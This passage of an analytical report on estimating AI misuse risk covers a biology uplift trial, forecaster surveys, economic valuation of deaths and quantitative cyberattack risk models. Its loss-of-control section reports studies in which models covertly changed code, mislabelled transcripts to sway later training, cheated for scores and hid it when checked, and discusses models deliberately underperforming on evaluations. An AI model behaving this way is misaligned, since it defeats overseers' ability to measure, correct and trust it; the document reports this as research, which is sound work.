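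Past rates could also mislead because people change their behaviour. The number of jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s, and a well-publicised outbreak might similarly inspire imitators. But most terrorists want attention for a cause and can get it with bombs or guns, and a contagious virus would also kill their own supporters. According to Transformer, people with the motive for a biological attack rarely have the skill. If that's the main reason attacks have been so rare, a tool that supplies the skill could make the historical rate a poor guide to future attacks.

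### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether models supply that skill. Active Site, a non-profit research group, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, they worked on five tasks that together resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus.

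Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions or teachers. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance in the full sample, but was significant among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions.

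The trial had little power to detect an effect because only nine people completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% interval for the main outcome runs from a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.62 times that rate.

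After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that a novice with AI was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than not, and a very large one is unlikely. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Someone with more than the trial's eight weeks might go on to complete the tasks.

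Righetti, a co-author of the trial, had set the level for his AI coach at a gain of 10 percentage points. The trial's main result was a loss of 1.4 points. But the top of its interval is 2.62 times the 6.6% baseline, or about 17%, a gain of nearly 11 points. So the trial makes a gain of 10 points look unlikely but doesn't quite exclude it.

The trial was also easier than a real attack in important ways. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and let people practise each one separately. None of the nine people who finished the core tasks showed that they could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project alone. But a determined attacker might spend more than eight weeks, and would by now have better models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

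### Why written tests look more alarming

The gains are much larger on written tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of questions relevant to biological security. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI models also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores.

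Much of the concern about novices comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments. According to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, experts averaged 22% on their portions of the test, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. METR notes that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 already outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their specialities.

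The gap between 28% and 55% explains much of this. A novice can fail to get an answer that the model is able to give, because the novice doesn't know what to ask or which details to mention. Experts write the test questions in precise technical language, so the model gets much better questions than a beginner would ask. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the model, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

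Laboratory work also depends on physical skill, such as keeping samples free of contamination or recognising unhealthy cells by eye. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show a technique rather than just describe it. The chance of failure also grows with the number of steps. If someone gets each of ten steps right 80% of the time and can't repeat any of them, the whole procedure works about 11% of the time.

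But the models were also wrong at times. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The security groups SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' conversations and found that incorrect advice was frequent, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Physical skill may remain a barrier for years, but the trial is less reassuring about the future because developers are steadily reducing their models' mistakes.

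Developers' own studies have mostly tested planning, as Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 did. In 2024 OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and found that a model's help improved accuracy slightly, by 0.88 points out of ten for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant. In a 2026 study by Anthropic, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with a model's help and 0.37 without it, a significant difference, although graders considered no plan fully workable. These results are a reason to consider experts as well as novices. In Righetti's calculation, doubling the laboratory success of trained biologists alone would raise the baseline risk by about three-quarters.

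Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that, since the summer of 2025, AI agents have become able to do some biological design work by themselves, and experts can use them to test many more designs than before. Repeating the trial with novices would not measure how much agents help experts.

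### What forecasters expect

When there is so little data, researchers can ask specialists for probabilities. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biological security and 22 superforecasters how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic in 2028 would kill more than 100,000 people. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

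Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then tested o3 and found that it had already done so by April 2025. Taken at face value, this would mean the experts' estimate for the present should be 1.5%.

There are good reasons to doubt the earlier survey's forecast of how a high-scoring model would affect the risk of an outbreak. When the institute surveyed a different group of 77 people later in 2025, after o3's result, the median estimate of that risk was again 0.3%. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes this second survey, which defined the outbreak as one causing at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The experts in the earlier survey may have assumed that a model with such a high score would also give far better practical help than o3 did.

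The second survey also asked people to predict the results of Active Site's trial. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were the most accurate, predicting 8% and 16%. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a follow-up lowered their forecast of a large outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

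The estimate changed little for such a surprising result, which is consistent with a novice's laboratory skill being only one link in the chain. When Parry and colleagues asked people to imagine a future trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, a fivefold difference, their median estimate of the risk roughly doubled, to 0.7%.

The median also doesn't show how much respondents disagreed. In the second survey, a quarter of the first answers were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%, a 200-fold difference. The survey's definition of a human-caused outbreak also includes laboratory accidents. The 1977 influenza pandemic, which killed an estimated 700,000 people, may have begun with such an accident or with a vaccine trial. A similar outbreak would count towards the 0.3% even if it involved no attacker and no AI model.

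### What safeguards could prevent

In the 2025 study, the institute asked experts to suppose that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. Their median estimate of the risk was then 1.25% a year. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against attempts to bypass their refusals and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. By these estimates, the two safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

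Experts gave a lower risk if half of all non-experts could make influenza (1.25%) than if a model scored high on a test (1.5%), which is odd because the first is much closer to an actual attack. The difference may be noise, but it suggests that these forecasts can't support fine comparisons. The drop in risk from safeguards is more believable because it is large.

The estimate also assumes that the safeguards work, and one AI company can't provide them all. The scenario with protected models requires every leading developer to keep its weights private. Anthropic discovered in 2026 that its biological filters had not run on its contractors' conversations for 11 months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's review found no clearly concerning misuse. DNA screening depends on governments, and the United States has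 recently imposed new rules on DNA orders, according to an article listed by Homeland Security Newswire.

### From a probability to a number of deaths

An outbreak that meets the definition kills at least 100,000 people, so the institute's forecast of a 0.3% annual chance implies at least 300 expected deaths a year, and its forecast of 1.5% implies at least 1,500. For comparison, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible".

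The minimum is calculated as if every such outbreak killed exactly 100,000 people. If the average outbreak killed 2.5 million, as in Righetti's estimate, the same probabilities would give 7,500 and 37,500 deaths a year. If each outbreak killed as many people as COVID-19, the figures would be 60,000 and 300,000.

| Deaths per outbreak | Expected deaths a year at 0.3% | At 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (the minimum) | 300 | 1,500 |
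| 2.5 million | 7,500 | 37,500 |
| 20 million | 60,000 | 300,000 |

The average number of deaths per epidemic is hard to estimate because it depends heavily on a few enormous pandemics. Most of the sources Righetti compared imply an average of between 1 million and 4.5 million. When he excluded epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. More than half of the average therefore seems to come from disasters larger than the 1918 pandemic. The experts he consulted thought a human-caused epidemic of that size was much less likely than the historical pattern implies, perhaps because a virus that deadly would be very hard to design.

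None of the rows shows how many deaths are attributable to AI. The difference between the two columns comes closer because it compares the risk with and without a more capable model, but it covers AI in general, not the marginal risk of a single company's model.

### Putting a price on deaths

To compare deaths with economic damage, economists use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people or governments spend on reducing the risk of death, per death prevented. If 100,000 people would each pay $70 for a measure that cuts their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life would be $7 million. This figure is based on small reductions in risk, so it doesn't imply that anyone would agree to die for $7 million or let a particular person die to save that amount.

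The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers valued each death at $7 million in *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* (2020), which estimated what the pandemic would cost the United States. They expected about 625,000 deaths by the autumn of 2021, at a cost of $4.4 trillion. They added $7.6 trillion for lost output, $2.6 trillion for lasting damage to survivors' health and $1.6 trillion for poorer mental health. Early deaths made up just over a quarter of the total, and all harm to health, including deaths, made up just over half.

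Cutler and Summers published their estimate in October 2020, and American deaths from COVID-19 have since passed 1.1 million. At the same value of $7 million per death, that many deaths would come to $7.7 trillion. The value assigned to each death matters just as much as the number of deaths. American agencies have recently used values above $13 million, which would nearly double the total. An estimate that counts only deaths can also be much too low. Cutler and Summers's total works out at about $26 million for every death they expected, because a pandemic also does so much damage to people who survive it.

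One objection to this method is that it values small risks to many people, and there is little reason to think the same price holds for a disaster. At $7 million each, the 20 million deaths worldwide in the pandemic come to $140 trillion, which is more than the whole world produces in a year. No one could pay that much, so it's hard to interpret the figure as what people would give up to prevent the deaths. If a pandemic killed enough people to stop hospitals, food supplies or governments from working, each further death might also do more harm than the last.

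The price put on a life also depends on income. People in poor countries can pay less for safety, so using each country's own figure would make the same outbreak look less serious in Malawi than in Switzerland. Using one figure for everyone avoids this but doesn't reflect what people pay. Age raises a similar problem. Most people who died of COVID-19 were old, so economists get a lower total when they price years of life instead of lives. The 1918 pandemic would look worse by the same method because it killed many young adults.

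A government that refuses to put a price on a life, as some people think it should, still has to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths, and its decisions will imply a price that nobody has examined. But an estimate can report deaths and money separately. For an epidemic that is usually clearer, because a combined total of a trillion dollars doesn't show how much is lost business and how much is lost lives.

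Adding the value of lives lost to the value of lost output can also count some harm twice. If a worker who dies would have earned another $1.2 million, the lost output may already include that sum. The $7 million covers what the worker's life was worth to the worker, including the things those earnings would have bought, so adding the full $1.2 million could overstate the loss by up to 17%. The overlap was probably small for COVID-19, because most people who died had retired and most of the lost output came from closures and fear of infection. It would be larger for a disease that killed people of working age.

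Righetti values his estimated 12,000 additional deaths a year at $8.75 million each, for a total of $105 billion, and concludes that his AI coach would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But that definition counts deaths separately from economic damage, and it refers to the size of a harm, whereas his $105 billion is an average over many years, nearly all of them without an attack.

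## From a capability test to an expected loss

Righetti's calculation starts with a number of people and ends with a number of deaths. Two papers from December 2025 use a similar approach to get from an AI model's results on hacking tests to the yearly loss from cyberattacks in dollars. Both come mainly from SaferAI, a research organisation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack.

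The two teams, which largely overlap, object that safety frameworks measure only what a model can do. A developer that adds safeguards when a model crosses a capability threshold hasn't measured the risk, so it can't tell how much the safeguards reduce it. Murray and colleagues want to be able to say, for example, that if a model reaches a certain test score, they are 90% confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year. Their results so far fall well short of this, and they recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions.

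### Four factors

Each risk model, as they call these calculations, multiplies four factors:

expected loss per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose that 100 criminal groups each attempt five attacks a year, that 2% of attempts succeed, and that each success does $5 million of damage. That makes 500 attempts, 10 successes and $50 million a year. Then suppose that AI tools attract new groups, speed up their work, improve their chances and help them do more damage:

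| Factor | Without AI | Increase | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 100 | 30% | 130 |
| Attempts per group per year | 5 | 20% | 6 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 50% | 3% |
| Damage per success | $5 million | 20% | $6 million |
| Expected loss per year | $50 million | 181% | $140 million |

The increases multiply, so the total is 2.8 times as high even though no single factor doubles (1.3 × 1.2 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 2.8). Murray and colleagues divide the growth among the factors by comparing the logarithms of the increases. In this example, the higher chance of success accounts for 39% of the growth, the new groups for 25%, and the other two factors for 18% each.

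### Choosing the attacks

A cyberattack has an actor, a target and a method, and Murray and colleagues' lists of these give 560 possible combinations. They keep only the nine scenarios that are common, realistic and distinct, and in which they expect AI to help noticeably. The attackers range from an amateur with a few days and at most $1,000 to a leading state's top cyber unit. Within each of two pairs, the scenarios differ mainly in the size of the target, to show whether AI lets the same attackers take on larger victims.

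They then divide each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 things attackers try to do, such as getting into a network, gaining an administrator's rights, moving to other computers and stealing data. An attack succeeds only if every necessary step succeeds, so they multiply the steps' chances of success. If there are two independent ways to complete a step, the step fails only if both ways fail. For example, if tricking an employee has a 30% chance of getting the attacker in and using a software flaw has a 40% chance, the overall chance of getting in is 1 − (0.7 × 0.6), or 58%.

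Finer steps are easier to match to a test, but they also make it easier to leave something out. An expert who estimates how often state hackers get into a network implicitly counts every route, including ones nobody has listed. If the expert estimates three named routes instead, the total omits any others. Murray and colleagues therefore leave a step whole when they have data on how often it succeeds but not on how attackers do it.

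### Ransomware without AI

The most detailed published example concerns ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In this example, the attackers are groups of about ten people who rent the software from a larger criminal organisation, and their victims are companies with 75 to 250 employees. The attackers break in through flaws in internet-connected systems, copy the victim's data so that they can also threaten to publish it, and lock the originals.

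Nobody has a list of such groups. Murray and colleagues estimate that about 700 groups and individuals rent ransomware. They assume that roughly 200 of these are ten-person groups and that 80 of those attack companies of this size. About 40% of the 80, or 32, both steal and lock data, and 29% of the 32 get in through software flaws. That leaves about 10 groups, with a range of 1 to 40.

They estimate the number of attempts in three ways. A ten-person group has time for about 150 attacks a year. Past cases suggest 350, and the income needed to keep the group together suggests 400. They settle on 200, with a range of 75 to 500.

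The estimate of 350 from past cases may be up to ten times too high. It starts from three or four successful attacks a year per person and multiplies by ten for the group. But some of the underlying figures count successes per "affiliate", the criminals' word for a customer who rents the software, and those affiliates may be whole groups, as they are elsewhere in the same risk model. Any error would have less effect on the final figure, which relies more on the time available.

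For the chance of success, the main steps have these estimates:

| Step | Chance of success without AI |
|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% |
| Running malicious software | 50% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% |
| Reaching other computers | 65% |
| Locking the files | 80% |

Together these come to about 11%, close to the 10% that Murray and colleagues use when they estimate the number of attempts. About 30% of victims then pay. In round numbers, 10 groups that each make 200 attempts a year at a 10% success rate would carry out 200 successful attacks, and 60 victims would pay. If each pays $100,000, the average ransom these groups hope for, the payments total $6 million a year. The risk model adds the victims' recovery costs to the ransoms, although economists would count only the recovery costs as damage and treat the ransoms as transfers.

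### From a test score to a changed factor

The next step is to estimate how each factor changes when the attackers have an AI model of a given ability. Murray and colleagues considered about two dozen sets of hacking tests and chose two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, with difficulty measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people for reporting them. It has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the researchers had a language model rank the tasks and asked a security expert to check part of the ranking.

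They then ask experts to imagine an AI model that can solve a particular task, and everything easier, more than nine times out of ten. The experts estimate, for example, the chance that a ransomware group with full use of that model would get into a network. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty produces a curve that links test results to each factor.

To use the curve, they must place a real model on it, which is fairly simple for Cybench. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 20 of the benchmark's tasks (they count 42), so they assume it can solve the easiest 20. The hardest of these took the fastest human team 45 minutes, and the nearest task on their curve took 43 minutes.

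BountyBench is harder to handle. OpenAI's o3 solved five of its 47 tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. The researchers add up these ranks to get 113, then count up from the easiest task until the ranks give nearly the same sum. This takes 14 tasks, whose ranks add up to 105. They therefore treat o3 as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder, although it solved only two of those 14 and three of the 33 harder ones. They call the procedure imperfect, and this result suggests that the difficulty ranking has little to do with which tasks o3 could solve.

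The comparison is also dated, because the "state of the art" in these results is from October 2025, almost a year before OpenAI released Astra. The other level in the results, an AI model that can reliably solve all the tasks in both sets, is probably a better guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

### Asking nine experts

In the Delphi method, experts give their judgements in rounds. They first answer alone, then see and discuss one another's answers, then answer again. Answering alone first keeps a confident speaker from setting everyone's estimate, and the discussion lets people correct mistakes or learn of evidence they had missed.

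Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each question, the experts gave their best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. Experts chose their own confidence level because this is meant to reduce the common tendency to give too narrow a range. The ransomware scenario had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had 50 questions to answer in each round. This took so much time that the human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against smaller companies.

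Their discussion shows why the answers differed. Some argued that AI wouldn't create many new groups, because the main obstacle is getting accepted by a ransomware supplier, not technical skill. One supplier, LockBit, asked newcomers for a one-bitcoin deposit. Others thought that new groups could use old ransomware whose code is public. Some expected AI to increase the number of attempts by automating the slowest technical work, while others thought that more attacks would attract too much attention from the police.

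The experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of groups, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI model became more capable. Some individual answers were also hard to explain. One expert gave a value that was a third of the figure for a world without AI, and another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability.

### Language models in place of experts

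For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, instead of the experts. They gave it five professional profiles, such as a malware analyst and a specialist in network defence, and asked for estimates and reasons under each profile. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

Human experts and language models both made estimates for the ransomware scenario, so the two can be compared. The models' probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower than the experts', by up to 70%. If the estimates of groups, attempts and damage were each 70% too low, multiplying them would give a total that is 97% too low. The experts expected a much larger increase in total loss than the models did, in some cases more than ten times larger.

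The language models also sometimes predicted that an AI model would help less if it could solve harder tasks, although the instructions said it could solve all the easier ones as well. Their answers varied less than the experts'. That could reflect real agreement, but the five profiles used the same language model, with the same training, so they may also share the same mistakes.

### Simulating the uncertainty

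Multiplying everyone's best guesses would give a single number without the ranges, and that number would often be too low. For example, the most likely value for the baseline number of ransomware groups is 10, and the range is 1 to 40. The true number could be 30 above the best guess but only 9 below it, so the average of the possible values is higher than 10.

Murray and colleagues describe such quantities with a PERT distribution, a curve with a minimum *a*, a most likely value *m* and a maximum *b*. Its average is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6. If 1 and 40 were the absolute limits, the average number of groups would be 13.5. By the same formula, the average number of attempts would be about 229 instead of 200. Multiplying the averages gives about 3,100 attempts a year, compared with 2,000 from the best guesses. (Their actual limits are a little wider, because they allow some chance that the truth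 lies outside the expert's range.)

A Monte Carlo simulation then repeats the calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each run picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. The results form a distribution of possible annual losses. Using one expert per run avoids combining, for example, an optimist's estimate of the number of attacks with a pessimist's estimate of the damage.

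The spread in the results reflects only uncertainty about the average annual loss, not how much losses would vary from year to year. Even if everyone knew the average was $50 million, losses might be $5 million one year and $300 million the next.

### Results for the nine scenarios

The expected loss is higher with AI of October 2025 than without AI in seven scenarios and lower in two. The table leaves out exact multiples because Murray and colleagues present their results as illustrations, not forecasts.

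| Scenario | Attackers | Expected loss with AI of October 2025 | Notable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake invoices sent by email | One amateur | Higher | Largest increase of the nine |
| Data theft with bought passwords | One to three people | Higher | More attacks, but no better chance of success |
| Theft and sale of passwords | One to three people | Higher | Some factors fall |
| Flooding websites with traffic | About ten professionals | Higher | Some factors fall |
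| Ransomware, smaller companies | About ten people | Higher | More groups and many more successful attacks |
| Ransomware, large companies | About ten people | Lower | Lower estimate of ransom payments |
| Sabotage of a regional power company | Capable state or similar institution | Higher | Successful attacks grow faster than for the large company |
| Sabotage of a large power company | Capable state or similar institution | Higher | AI can't yet help with the most advanced attacks |
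| Espionage against an arms maker | Top unit of a leading state | Lower | All four factors fall |

The large increase for invoice fraud is plausible because language models are already good at writing personal emails and researching their recipients. The main cause of the increase varies across the nine scenarios, but it is never the number of attempts per attacker. There is no clear sign that AI helps amateurs more than experts, or the reverse. If an AI model could solve all the test tasks, the expected losses would rise further and the ranges would generally widen.

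The two decreases are suspicious, and Murray and colleagues offer two explanations. The language models' estimates factored in the possibility that AI tools would mislead and hinder skilled attackers. Their ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowers the average even if the most likely value goes up.

For example, suppose that the baseline damage per attack runs from $1 million to $20 million, with $2 million most likely. By the PERT formula, the average is $4.8 million. If a language model raises the most likely value to $2.2 million but lowers the maximum to $5 million, the average falls to $2.5 million. The average almost halves even though the estimate for a typical attack rises slightly. This effect could explain at least part of the fall in the espionage scenario. It could also be hiding some of the increase in other scenarios.

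### When a few events make up most of the loss

An expected loss of $50 million a year could mean ten attacks a year costing $5 million each, or a 1-in-2,000 chance each year of a single $100 billion attack. Only the second would count as severe harm under OpenAI's 2025 framework. Most of the nine scenarios resemble the first. A company with at most $50 million in annual revenue is very unlikely to suffer $1 billion of damage, California's threshold for a single incident. The sabotage of a large power company could most clearly reach that threshold, since the attackers aim to cause billions of dollars in direct losses.

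How much very large events matter depends on how quickly they become rarer as they grow. With a heavy-tailed distribution, they become rarer so slowly that a few of them make up much of the total. A simple example is a power law. Among events that cost more than $1 billion, the share that cost more than *x* billion is

share above *x* = 1 / *x*^α

where α is called the tail exponent. A lower exponent means a heavier tail. If α is 1.5, then 0.1% of billion-dollar events pass $100 billion. If α is 0.7, the share is 4%, which is 40 times as high.

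The exponent also determines whether the average loss is finite. With an exponent of 0.7, events ten times as large are about five times as rare. Losses between $10 billion and $100 billion therefore add twice as much to the average as losses between $1 billion and $10 billion, and losses between $100 billion and $1 trillion add twice as much again. The sum grows without limit, so the average is infinite and there is no usable figure to report. The average is infinite whenever the exponent is 1 or less. With an exponent of 1.5, each tenfold range adds less than a third as much as the range below it, and the average is $3 billion.

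No attack can destroy more than the world contains, so real losses do have a limit. But with a heavy enough tail, the average depends mostly on where the analyst puts that limit:

| Largest possible loss | Average loss if α = 0.7 | Average loss if α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $7 billion | $2.7 billion |
| $10 trillion | $35 billion | $3.0 billion |

Past attacks can't settle which exponent is right for the largest losses, because so few have cost more than $1 billion. If there had been ten, the chance that none of them passed $100 billion would be about 67% with an exponent of 0.7 and 99% with an exponent of 1.5. The absence of such an attack is therefore only weak evidence for the lighter tail. Analysts can instead estimate the exponent from the many smaller losses, but they must then assume that an attack on a national power grid follows the same pattern as an attack on a dentist's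 office.

In the SaferAI risk models, the PERT curve for damage has a maximum set by the experts' ranges, so the simulation can't produce an event far outside them. Murray and colleagues accept that this probably makes their totals too low if the tail is heavy, and they recommend modelling extreme events separately. In the cyber paper, they also suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that losses exceed a certain amount. That probability would suit the harm thresholds in safety frameworks better than an average would.

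### From tests to real attacks

Estimating real attacks from test scores is probably the weakest part of the method. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests whether a model can deceive an employee or negotiate a ransom, yet the method uses them to estimate those factors too. Several of the nine experts found it hard to judge from a hacking test whether an AI model would also be a better negotiator.

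Murray and colleagues reply that trials comparing attackers with and without AI would provide better evidence, but that they are expensive and nobody could run a realistic one with a state's best hackers. Such trials also cover only existing models, whereas experts can be asked about a test result that no model has reached. These are good reasons to use test scores, but they don't make the estimates accurate. In biology, forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices with AI would finish the core tasks in Active Site's trial.

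### Defenders and access

The risk models include AI's improvements to attackers' tools but not to defenders' tools. Murray and colleagues justify this by arguing that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders, and they say the method could include defence later. Attackers may be faster in the first months after a release, but over several years companies will use AI to find and repair their own flaws. If defenders in the invented example brought the chance of success back down from 3% to 2%, the expected loss would fall from $140 million to $94 million, even with more groups attacking more often. OpenAI plans to give some defenders Astra's strongest security functions first so that they have a head start.

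The calculations also assume that every attacker has full use of the AI model, unhindered by safeguards. The researchers point to recent cases of attackers bypassing leading models' safeguards. They could add a multiplier for access, as Anterola and colleagues do. A developer would need one to estimate the benefit of its own restrictions. If only half the attackers in the example got access, the $90 million that AI adds would fall to roughly $45 million.

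A developer would also need to change the comparison. The risk models compare a world in which attackers use AI fully with one in which they don't use it at all. A developer deciding whether to release one more model needs to know how much risk that model would add, which could be a small part of the $90 million if similar models are already available.

### Factors that move together

When attacks become more likely to succeed, more people will probably try them, but the simulation doesn't link the two within an expert's estimates. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out to be a weak or a strong hacking tool. If it's weak, 60 groups attack and 1% of attempts succeed. If it's strong, 200 groups attack and 5% succeed. The averages are 130 groups and 3%, as in the invented example, so using them gives the same $140 million. But many groups and a high success rate always occur together here,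 so the true expected loss is $191 million, or 36% higher.

Murray and colleagues left out such links to keep the calculation manageable, and they suggest adding them in future work. They also describe a more serious shared cause of error. If testers fail to draw out everything a model can do, or the model deliberately performs badly, the estimates in every scenario will be too low. They expect the chance of this to outweigh any other number in the calculation.

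### Checking the estimates

It's hard to test whether any of these figures are right. In one check, Murray and colleagues gave a security expert 12 probabilities to review, three of which they had deliberately falsified along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the check involved one person and fairly familiar attacks without AI, so it doesn't show that experts can recognise a wrong estimate of what a future model would add.

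They also propose publishing predictions before trials of AI-assisted hacking and comparing the risk models with security companies' records. One of their ransomware models predicts that each group will carry out more attacks once AI models can solve all of BountyBench, and the increase should be large enough for those companies to notice. If it doesn't appear, the estimate was probably wrong, or defenders or safeguards prevented the increase. Even if attacks do increase, the cause will be uncertain because AI models and criminal methods are both changing quickly.

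### What OpenAI discloses

OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it currently estimates "the severity and probability of harm" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for cyberattacks and for loss of control. It is still developing an approach for harmful manipulation. The passage includes no estimates, formula, baseline or method for combining expert judgements.

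The framework's risk tiers list what a model can do rather than how much loss to expect, though OpenAI describes its cyber tiers as a system that "incorporates risk estimates". The middle cyber tier, for example, covers a model that removes bottlenecks for small organisations that want to carry out more attacks. To turn that into an expected loss, OpenAI would need to estimate how many such organisations there are, how many more attacks they would attempt, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. It may have done this internally, but outsiders can't tell which of those numbers led it to accept or reject a risk. They can at least find the SaferAI papers' estimate of 350 attacks a year and dispute it.

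## Harms without precedent: expert surveys and verbal risk ratings

Loss of control is the hardest risk on OpenAI's list to quantify. Analysts can start from the number of criminal groups for a cyberattack, or from the death tolls of past pandemics for an epidemic. They have no such starting point for three other harms that developers fear: a model acting against its developer's wishes on a large scale, a model sabotaging the training or testing of later models, and AI systems taking over so much of AI research that people can no longer check it.

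### Why there is nothing to count

None of these harms has happened on a catastrophic scale, and smaller events are poor evidence about catastrophic ones. Developers replace their leading models every few months, so good behaviour by an old model is weak evidence about a new one. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic does count experience with earlier models as evidence, which is reasonable as long as each new model resembles the last.

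Successful sabotage could also go unnoticed. If a model deliberately did mediocre work on a safety experiment, researchers would see only a disappointing result, and such results are common anyway. Any count of sabotage cases would therefore be too low, and it would miss the most skilful ones.

The size of the harm is just as uncertain, because sabotage would do most of its damage by making a later disaster more likely. Anthropic reasons that if sabotage raised the chance of a global catastrophe by half, its expected harm would be about half the catastrophe's original expected harm. But that increase could be from 2% to 3% or from 0.02% to 0.03%, and the reasoning doesn't establish which is more realistic.

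Researchers therefore use indirect evidence, such as simulations. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues put leading models into invented high-stakes situations, and some of the models covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud, or mislabelled transcripts to influence later results. Developers can use labelled transcripts in training, so the mislabelling comes close to sabotaging later models. But researchers design these scenarios to bring out bad behaviour, so they don't show how often it would happen in ordinary use.

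Researchers can also make a misaligned model on purpose. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic trained an early version of its Opus 4.8 model to pursue high scores by any means. The model then cheated in situations that its training hadn't covered, and often tried to hide the cheating when told that someone would check. It seemed to behave well when there was no score to pursue.

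Estimating an overall level of risk from evidence like this requires judgement. Researchers can collect probabilities from many specialists, which is called expert elicitation, or a developer can present its own argument about the risk and summarise the conclusion in words.

### A survey of 272 experts

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk. They used the Delphi method, as Murray and colleagues had for cyberattacks. Of the specialists, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025, before the incidents of 2026.

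For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. The experts answered once assuming that governments and companies would add no new protections against AI risks, and once assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

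Without new protections, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These are the figures for five of them:

| Risk | No new protections | Pragmatic protections |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
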